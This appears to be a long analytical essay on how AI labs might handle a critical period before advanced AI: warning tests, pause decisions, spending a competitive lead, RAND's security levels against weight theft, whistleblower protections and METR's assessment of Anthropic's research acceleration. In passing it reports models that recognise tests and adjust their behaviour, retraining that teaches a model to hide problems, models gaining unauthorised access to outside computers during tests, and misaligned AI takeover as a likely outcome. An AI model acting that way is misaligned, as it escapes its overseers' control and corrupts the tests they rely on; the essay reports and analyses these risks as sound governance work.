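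Byrnes thinks AGI fails at the first step. Suppose somebody asks an AGI to do what Jeff Bezos did and build an enormously valuable company. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business because none existed, and Bezos's company made a fortune partly by inventing it. An AGI would also be valuable because it could invent things like this, so its owners couldn't specify in advance what it should do each day.

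A list of forbidden acts wouldn't solve this. An AGI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is, while one that reliably obeys the spirit would need only a single item, "don't do bad things." Developers don't know how to guarantee either kind of obedience.

The engineers' reason for taking such care does apply to AGI. Byrnes's colleagues couldn't rehearse inside the sun's corona, so their instrument had to work the first time it got there, and it did. Similarly, a lab can't safely rehearse the moment when AGIs get a real chance to take power. Byrnes therefore considers deep understanding and quantitative tests the bare minimum, even though nobody yet knows how to apply them to AGI. He supposes that a usable specification would describe the system's motives rather than its actions.

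This is awkward for the bootstrapping plan, which relies on raising power gradually. Byrnes compares the plan to checking whether a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere by testing one at a tenth of the planned yield, then at two tenths. The small tests would show little about the full-yield weapon unless somebody understood the physics.

One reader suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as having a language model do one defined job correctly 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still crash at speed in cold rain. Another reader was more hopeful, because a lab would run a datacentre of AIs and could have them check one another. If each failed independently once in a thousand times, two would fail together once in a million. But copies of one model share the same weights and probably many of the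 same faults, so the true rate of joint failure could be much closer to one in a thousand.

Engineering methods fit the early stages of bootstrapping best, since somebody can specify what a research assistant that sorts papers or checks code should do. A lab could adopt near-miss analysis and deliberate attacks on its own systems now, because neither depends on a specification for AGI. Byrnes doubts that the labs will do the rest, because he thinks they lack the ability, the culture, the time and usually even the desire.

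### Five decisions to make before the first alarm

In a critical period, a lab may have days to settle matters that would normally take months. It has to know what counts as a warning, who hears about it, who decides, what happens in the meantime, and how work restarts. The fullest published account from inside a lab is Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024). Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, but he stressed that the document was his own opinion and did not commit the company to anything.

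Warnings will mostly come from tests of dangerous capabilities. In 2024 a lab could leave enough margin in its tests to improve a model somewhat before testing it again. Bowman expected that margin to disappear once AI sped up research. A lab would then have to assess every significant advance, including those it learned of from published research or from watching its users, so the tests would need to be fast and mostly automatic. The model might also recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Bowman wanted results clear enough to convince outsiders, because an unnecessary pause would be expensive and would damage the lab's credibility. It makes sense to agree on the thresholds early, before a launch depends on the results.

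The news then has to reach people who can interpret it. Telling everyone about a near miss conflicts with keeping research closed, but a lab could compromise by sharing a description of the model's behaviour while withholding the training method that produced it.

Bowman described three lines of defence for the decision itself. Safety teams do the work, a compliance team and a stress-testing team look for errors and give a second approval, and the board takes the final decision with outside help. He also proposed a test for the written rules, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI risk. If a rival adopted the rules and put someone in charge who thought AGI safety was mostly nonsense, good rules would still make that company behave safely, or at least make its failure obvious to everyone. Bowman doubted that Anthropic's rules could pass unless trusted outside bodies judged the evidence.

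Three layers of approval work better for a planned release than for an alarm on a Saturday night. If the board takes two weeks to meet, a lab with a four-month lead loses more than a tenth of that lead before anyone votes. Following the example of the aircraft carrier, the lab could let whoever is on duty stop the run at once and require the board's approval only to restart it.

That arrangement also determines what the lab does by default. In most companies work continues until somebody stops it, so disagreement favours the people who want to carry on. Bowman reverses this for the most dangerous systems by barring the lab from proceeding until it has an adequate safety case, a report giving evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances. Staff also need something to do by default, or they will end up idle, as Arnold feared.

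Restarting is the least developed part of most plans. In a fairly specific procedure from Anthropic, researchers audit a model, trace any warning sign to its cause, rewind training to an earlier point and try again. If the signs keep returning, they change their approach. A lab that retrained until the warning signs disappeared might only have taught the model to hide the problem. Arnold's reading list includes a useful principle from another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, that nobody can trust a "yes" from a process that could never have produced a "no". Bowman accepted that a pause might have no foreseeable end, and wanted the company to prepare its finances and morale for that possibility.

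### One long pause or many short ones

Arnold's lab might have to stop at any step. Later planners have mostly tried to save their time for the point when AI can do alignment research for them.

In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky explains the hurry by citing an analysis implying that only months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable. He thought it plausible that AI would surpass its supervisors before they had an aligned human-level system to help them, but saw no reason to put the chance above 50%. His 2022 "nearcast" had likewise planned for powerful AI arriving in a world much like the present one.

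In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets the goal of building AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is probably much easier than building an aligned superintelligence, and that such an AI could then help with that harder task. He is most optimistic about research that can be checked by experiments or formal proofs. Conceptual research is harder because people already disagree about which human work in that area is good. Even with such an AI, a lab could fail because it had too little time or devoted too little money and computing power to the research, and Carlsmith has no clever answer to this. He writes that holding back on capabilities remains extremely important. One reader feared that capabilities research would always be easier for AI, because success there can be measured by revenue and researchers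 can usually try again after a failure.

Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* applies this reasoning to an imaginary responsible company, Magma. Until AI speeds up software research more than about threefold, Magma should build capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety effort on preparation, including extreme security. After that, it should aim for safely automated progress, a long coordinated pause, or "self-destruction", meaning it gives up its place at the frontier. Bowman similarly made staying near the frontier perhaps his top priority for the first period.

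Arnold had asked whether a lab could accelerate for now and pause later without a plan for stopping that its employees understood and supported. If cultures change as slowly as the hospital example suggests, a company that has rewarded speed for years won't quickly become patient.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the most explicit rule for using a lead, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. They have several plans for different amounts of political will, and Plan C assumes a responsible company that leads by one to twelve months and will accept costly delays. By default, the company pauses when its AIs are just capable enough that, if aligned, they could take over both AI research and safety work. Pausing earlier would mean less help from AI during the pause, and going further would mean relying on systems that humans can't properly check. The company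 uses most of its lead during this pause, before handing the work to the AIs.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't claim that this is safe. They write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to behave less sensibly. Companies will probably race past the thresholds and lose effective control without ever deciding to hand it over, because events will become too fast for humans to follow. In Plan D, the leaders won't stop and the safety team can do nothing about it.

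How much time the AIs would need after the handover is very uncertain. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt guesses that with a lead of about one month, well-prepared AIs would have perhaps a 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, partly because they could find ways to gain more time. A commenter on *The Checklist* wanted more than three years before anyone needed to build much stronger AI to stay competitive.

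The safety work could take far longer than any lead would allow. *Diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning* imagines a rival three months from runaway progress and safety work that would normally take 25 to 125 years, or 100 to 500 times as long. The post therefore argues for an early handover, because humans checking every step would slow the AIs down. Greenblatt thinks AIs as capable as top experts might run more than thirty times faster than humans. At thirty times human speed, each AI could do seven and a half years of thinking in three months. Many copies could work at once, but they couldn't shorten a chain of discoveries in which each depends on the last. If the job really is that large, the better conclusion is that three months isn't enough.

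Public plans still cover this period in little detail. A member of Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* that Bowman's checklist and Karnofsky's nearcast were both insufficient for the stakes, but granted that neither was meant to be a full plan. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* considers Google's April 2025 plan the best from any frontier lab but lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to succeed.

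### Spending a four-month lead

Suppose a lab has a four-month lead, or a little over seventeen weeks, and each serious stop lasts six weeks, as Anthropic's November 2026 delay did at least. The rival keeps working during each stop unless the lab can persuade it to stop too. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What happens | Lead left |
|---|---|
| The lab never stops | 17 weeks |
| It stops twice | 5 weeks |
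| It stops twice, and a false alarm causes a third stop | None; the rival is almost a week ahead |
| It stops twice, and clears a false alarm after one week | 4 weeks |
| It stops twice, and a leak moves the rival forward two months | None; the rival is 3 weeks ahead |
| It stops twice, and the rival joins the second stop | 11 weeks |
| It stops twice, and the rival joins both times | 17 weeks |

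Five weeks is barely more than the month Greenblatt would leave for the AIs. If this lab spends both stops on early warnings, it has almost nothing left for the long pause that he and Larsen recommend. It would then have to choose between continuing with an unsafe system and letting its rival overtake it. Greenblatt and Larsen take the second option seriously, since it would free the whole company for safety research and show governments that the company meant what it said. But they think chief executives would almost certainly refuse.

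False alarms would be common even with good tests. Suppose the lab runs ten checks, one of which concerns a real danger, and each of the other nine has a one-in-ten chance of setting off a false alarm. The lab should expect about one false alarm for each real one. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but might miss the real danger. A short freeze while a few people investigate is usually better, because clearing a false alarm in one week rather than six saves five weeks of work. This only works if the investigators are free to conclude that the alarm was real.

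A lab that doesn't notice a leak may start its second pause believing it has an eleven-week lead when it has less than three weeks. But Greenblatt and Larsen describe a case where poor security means an early pause barely shortens the leader's lead. If the rival advances mostly by stealing the leader's work, it catches up somewhat during the six-week pause, then runs out of things to steal and stalls for about six weeks when it reaches the point where the leader paused. This doesn't hold if the rival is good at research, or if the leader waits so long to pause that the rival has already caught up.

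Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a deal between the United States and China, which is appealing because neither side loses its position if both pause. Each would need a way to check on the other, since a rival that secretly resumed after three weeks would gain three weeks. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends such an agreement, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ten years would be long enough even for the slow cultural change that Arnold described, but the lab in the example has seventeen weeks.

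## Preventing theft: RAND's security levels and what labs have reached

In that example, a single leak shortened the lab's lead by two months, and a thief who copied the weights could have eliminated it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is the main public guide to preventing such a theft. It sorts thieves into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and estimates the security level a lab would need to stop each class. RAND (2024), which published the report, offers the levels as a way to match defences to threats, not as a mandatory standard.

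### How RAND built the levels

The team interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government national security staff. The rest were security specialists from industry, former lab employees and experts on insider threats. The team used these interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are mundane. For example, the breach at LastPass, a password manager, began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out. Others are acts of espionage or war, such as bribery, blackmail, getting a spy hired, and a military takeover of the building.

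The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of thief was to succeed with it against an average technology company. RAND roughly averaged the scores and threw out any that contradicted known attacks. It then put each defence into the lowest level whose thieves could realistically use the method it defends against. Eight methods were feasible only for the two strongest classes, which are mostly governments, so a company that has only worried about criminals may not have considered those methods.

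The experts largely agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about strong ones. Some thought the third level's defences would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The lower levels therefore have broad expert support, but the upper two are a compromise between fundamentally different views.

### Five classes of thief

| Level | Thief it should stop | Size of the operation | Defences it adds |
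|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, encryption in transit, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and the lab's own employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
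| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as wiretapping | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, constant searching for unknown software flaws, eight layers |

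Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it. A lab can't make up for a gap in one place by strengthening another, because a thief needs only one route. Even excellent encryption won't prevent theft if somebody has left an unprotected copy of the weights on another machine.

SL3 is the first level that includes protection against employees, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a lab that has only reached SL2. The main remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights, through a narrow software interface that lets researchers run the model and experiment with it but not copy the weights.

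At SL4 the lab builds its most important protections into hardware instead of trusting software. One of them limits how fast data can leave, which slows theft because the weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. At ten megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in a little over two days. At a hundred kilobytes a second, copying them would take more than seven months, and the lab would have that long to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this too. Some considered such limits cheap and extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt normal service. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them, though the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

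A security level describes which attacks a lab can probably stop. A lab at SL4 should usually defeat a standard operation by an intelligence service, but the most capable states can mount more than a hundred of those a year. If the lab had a 95 per cent chance of defeating each attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would still give the thieves about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The levels also mostly assume that the thief is a foreign government. A lab whose own government might send agents into the building has a much harder problem.

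Nevo and colleagues thought a lab that prioritized the urgent steps could take most of them within about a year. These include gathering the copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to attack the lab's defences. The measures against the strongest states might take around five years, until about 2029. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

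### How this compares with the standard of 2017

At Yudkowsky's adequate level of opsec, a major government could not steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort. This level is closest to SL4. His example of a server room with no network connection is stricter and resembles SL5.

The difference arises partly because Yudkowsky and RAND expected labs to use their models differently. Yudkowsky described a project that kept its AGI to itself. RAND assumes that customers will want to reach the model over the internet at any hour, and even its SL5 allows an exception for the copies that serve them. A lab could probably get much closer to the 2017 standard by not selling access to its most dangerous model, but it would also have to restrict access for its own staff, who use these models for much of their work.

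RAND and Yudkowsky agree about the top of the scale. RAND expects that labs will need government help to reach SL5, which raises the difficulty Yudkowsky saw in military-grade protection, because a state that guards the weights may also want a say in how the lab uses them.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND chose to study weights partly because a lab has a reasonable chance of protecting them. Weights fill terabytes, and most people who use a model need only its answers, not the file. A model's architecture, the structure that exists before training, is harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many engineers have to know it.

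Weights are also the finished product of training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole only the ideas would still have to find the data and chips and do the training. Stealing the weights avoids all of that, and RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words.

A stolen training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which newer ones will soon surpass. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the report on weights, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years old needs eight times as much computing power to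 get the same result.

The follow-up lists 44 ways to steal such ideas and proposes five more levels, parallel to those for weights. The experts rated routes through people, such as careless conversations and conference talks, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of thief. The main defence is therefore to divide up knowledge so that few people know the whole of an important idea. This is ordinary need-to-know practice at the lower levels, but at the top two, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write, researchers might work in isolated buildings, undergo intensive vetting and accept limits on travel, remote work and whom they talk to.

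A lab might reasonably protect its weights at RAND's fourth security level and its ideas at only the second. It would then fail Yudkowsky's standard, which covered ideas as well as code, but this matters less if the critical period is short.

### What the labs claim

Labs seldom state publicly which RAND level they have reached. Anthropic's closest claim came in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard with the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop theft by criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded governments that target Anthropic specifically and a few non-state groups with comparable skills. Shortly before activation, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have lasting access to the systems that handle the weights, or who can request it. RAND's SL3 should stop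 a senior researcher who tries to steal the weights, so ASL-3 was arguably weaker on this point.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required controls such as access management and several layers of defence for models with "High" capability, but didn't tie them to a RAND level. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for "Critical" models and promised to halt further development of any such model until it had one.

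All of these are targets, and a company can miss one without outsiders knowing. In *Security*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that no lab had said so publicly. One informed guess is thin evidence, but it suggests that no lab was close to keeping out a determined state.

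The usual argument against stopping AI development depends on the labs' security. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive rejects a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But if such a state can copy a lab's weights, it gains the lab's progress, and ASL-3 did not cover theft by governments that single out Anthropic.

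### Anthropic's improvements in 2026

Anthropic tightened its security in 2026 after its models gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed this partly to "a failure of operational security". The changes went well beyond the test environments. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company temporarily moved 150 product engineers mainly onto security, began blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and cut the number of people and automated accounts that could access the model weights.

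By November Anthropic had built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mathur adds that it planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its ideas, and was replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Several of these steps resemble measures in RAND's upper levels. SL5, for instance, calls for software that the lab developed itself or got from an extremely reliable source. But a lab can adopt one SL5 measure and still have an SL2 weakness elsewhere, so nobody can work out Anthropic's level from a list of improvements.

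The company, which had already claimed protection against most criminals, also announced that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei thought the number was typical of what AI was helping companies across the industry find. The total is hard to interpret because it could include thousands of trivial faults and a handful that would have let a thief reach the weights, and it doesn't show how many faults remain.

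Anthropic's prospectus is somewhat better evidence that the effort was serious. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* reports that the company told prospective investors it had delayed pretraining to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, and warned that such delays could reduce its revenue and weaken its competitive position. Companies have legal reasons to be careful about what they tell investors, so the delay and its purpose are credible, but the disclosure doesn't establish that the new defences work.

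### Known thefts and leaks

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both leaks came from people outside the company who already had legitimate access.

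In the best-known intrusion at a frontier lab, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

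Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, pasted confidential material about Google's AI chips and supercomputers into a notes application on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The few PDFs were too small to trigger an alarm designed to detect terabytes of outgoing data. In January 2026 an American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

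*AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes a report by the journalist Beatrice Nolan that Anthropic had accidentally exposed details of its unreleased Mythos model, along with internal images and documents. She did not list the weights among the exposed material, but the lapse still reflects badly on Anthropic.

None of these cases involved a thief taking a closed model's weights from a frontier lab's own servers, but that is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND notes that most highly skilled intruders go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told its team that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and a 10 per cent chance that the public would hear of such a theft. Hearing nothing should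 lower that person's estimate only to about 47 per cent.

### How risk builds up over a year

The longer a lab holds dangerous weights, the more chances a thief has. If the chance of theft each month is *p*, independent of other months, the chance of at least one theft in *n* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a hypothetical monthly rate of 3 per cent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 per cent.

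| Monthly chance of theft | Over 6 months | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| 1.5% | 9% | 17% | 30% |

Halving either the monthly rate or the one-year period lowers the risk to about 17 per cent, and halving both lowers it to 9 per cent. To keep the risk below 5 per cent for a full year, the lab would need a monthly rate of about 0.4 per cent, roughly a seventh of the original.

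A lab can also modestly reduce the risk of theft by doing its security work before pretraining, as Anthropic did in November. If it already has the dangerous weights and spends six weeks strengthening its defences before the rate falls to 1.5 per cent, the risk over those six weeks and the following year is about 20 per cent. If it does the same work before pretraining, there are no new weights to steal during those six weeks, and the risk is about 17 per cent.

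Better security at one lab protects its lead, but does little to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands while its rivals stay easy to steal from. If five labs hold equally dangerous models and each faces the 3 per cent monthly rate, the chance that at least one loses its weights within a year is 84 per cent. If one lab halves its rate, that chance falls only to 81 per cent.

Real thefts don't follow such a simple formula. A state may spend a year preparing and then succeed within a week, and a thief who has got in once may be able to return for every later model. The monthly rates are also unknown, probably even to the labs. The arithmetic is useful mainly for showing that a risk that looks tolerable in one month can become very large over the year Yudkowsky had in mind.

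### Whether state-proof security costs too much

Security against states is slow and expensive, and the strictest measures make ordinary research harder. They also hinder safety work, since alignment researchers need to experiment with the weights too. Experts disagreed most sharply about these measures, and their estimates of the benefits and costs varied widely.

The objection looks stronger for the four-month lead in the earlier example. A 31 per cent chance of losing all seventeen weeks is an expected loss of about 5.2 weeks. Halving the monthly rate reduces that to 2.8 weeks, which saves 2.4. If the lab had to stop for six weeks to achieve this, it would lose more of its lead than it could expect to save. A chief executive could reasonably refuse on commercial grounds alone. But if a thief could cause a catastrophe with the model, the lab is protecting much more than its lead. The dispute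 over whether the security is worth the delay is therefore largely about how dangerous the model is, which is why RAND leaves the choice of level to those who can judge that.

RAND's main answer is that a lab can improve its security in stages. The early levels are mostly good practices that many companies already follow, and a lab can usually complete one level before paying for the next. But isolated networks and special hardware take years to develop, so a lab that waits until it has a dangerous model will start too late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice about protecting ideas, and recommend planning now for new buildings and staff vetting even if the lab may never need them.

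Better design could also reduce the burden. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn RAND's top level into detailed requirements, calls for standards that are made specifically for AI data centres and take productivity into account. That is a sensible aim, but much work remains between writing a standard and having a working data centre that has survived serious attempts to break in.

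The objection is right about SL5 for a model that answers customers over the internet, which nobody knew how to achieve in 2024, but it is a poor reason to put off easier steps. In 2024 RAND listed reducing the number of people with access to the weights among its urgent priorities, and Anthropic was still reducing that number in August 2026. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could never be secure unless the number fell to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. An interface that lets researchers use the weights without copying them makes the reduction less urgent, though researchers could still disclose what they remember.

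## Secrecy and trust inside labs: from OpenAI's exit agreements to METR's review of Anthropic

Encryption can't stop researchers from repeating what they remember, so a lab relies on contracts, habit and loyalty to keep them quiet. The same contracts can stop a researcher from telling anyone that the lab is doing something dangerous. Closure, or keeping research secret, was one of MIRI's criteria in 2017, and it conflicts with the need for staff and outsiders to hear about danger early enough to act on it. A useful warning often contains something the lab wants to protect. For example, an engineer who reports that a model began hiding its reasoning after a particular change to its training also reveals that change.

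A lab can ease the conflict between keeping secrets and allowing warnings by directing the warnings to people who can keep them confidential, such as board members or regulators. Since 2024, labs, their staff and legislators have argued over who should receive these warnings and how far a lab may restrict what the recipients repeat.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. They also couldn't acknowledge that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For some this was worth millions of dollars. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which they could sell their equity.

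Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He expected this to cost his family about 85 per cent of its net worth.

An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects trade secrets, but OpenAI's exit agreement also covered opinions. A former employee who said that OpenAI took too little care would have broken it without telling a rival anything useful. The restriction on opinions therefore added almost nothing to closure, and it discouraged the people best placed to warn the public from doing so.

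Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

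Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He wrote that it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### The right to warn, and the laws that followed

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The letter argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

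They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to tolerate it openly, and to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their last request, the hardest to reconcile with closure, was that employees be free to go public, even with confidential information, if their company had no adequate anonymous route. Employees would use such a route first if it existed, and would reveal no more than necessary if they went public.

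Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI that April illustrates why the signatories wanted rules. He said he had received a formal warning for giving board members a memo that described OpenAI's security as far too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, and he said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but it shows how easily an employer can see someone as a leaker when he considers himself a whistleblower.

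A California working group recommended whistleblower protections in a draft report in early 2025. According to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*, State Senator Scott Wiener was considering which of the group's recommendations to add to his bill, SB 53. The bill became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief directors and officers every quarter.

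SB 53 permits an employee to tell the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate, all of whom can act on a secret without publishing it. It does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. Its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another role who happens to find a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly concerns illegal conduct.

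European law has covered more people since August 2026, when EU whistleblower protection was extended to breaches of the AI Act. Contractors and former workers qualify, and they may sometimes go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act. But they must be reporting a breach, which is the same difficulty the letter's signatories raised. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers nationally and void contracts that waive the protection.

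### What METR saw at Anthropic

Whistleblower law helps once an employee has decided that something is wrong. It helps much less when the danger is a trend that shows up only in a company's combined data and that nobody inside considers misconduct. The rate at which AI is speeding up AI research is one such trend. It affects everything else in a critical period, because faster progress leaves less time between warnings.

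The most thorough outside attempt to measure how much a lab's AI research has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

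*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic, including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power spent on training, figures for algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and records of how much code the staff produced. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject met often with METR's team and did analysis for it. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

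METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Nobody could have worked out this figure from public information, because it depends on models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three such models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. thezvi adds that a sceptic looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued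 as before.

The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR said the figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

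The tests mostly have answers that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and METR may have given this too little weight.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly considered this very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up twelvefold just because its programmers do. It found no bottleneck likely to stop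 further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data it received. METR could publish its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings relied on the redacted material.

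McCandlish, now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

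METR complained that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for a question this important. Much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they had no access to it.

McCandlish's reason is a good reason to hide methods. By the 2017 standard, publishing a recipe for faster AI research would have been a serious failure of closure. The same reason is weaker as a defense of being vague about how fast the company is moving, because a rival could infer from a growth rate that something works, but not what it is.

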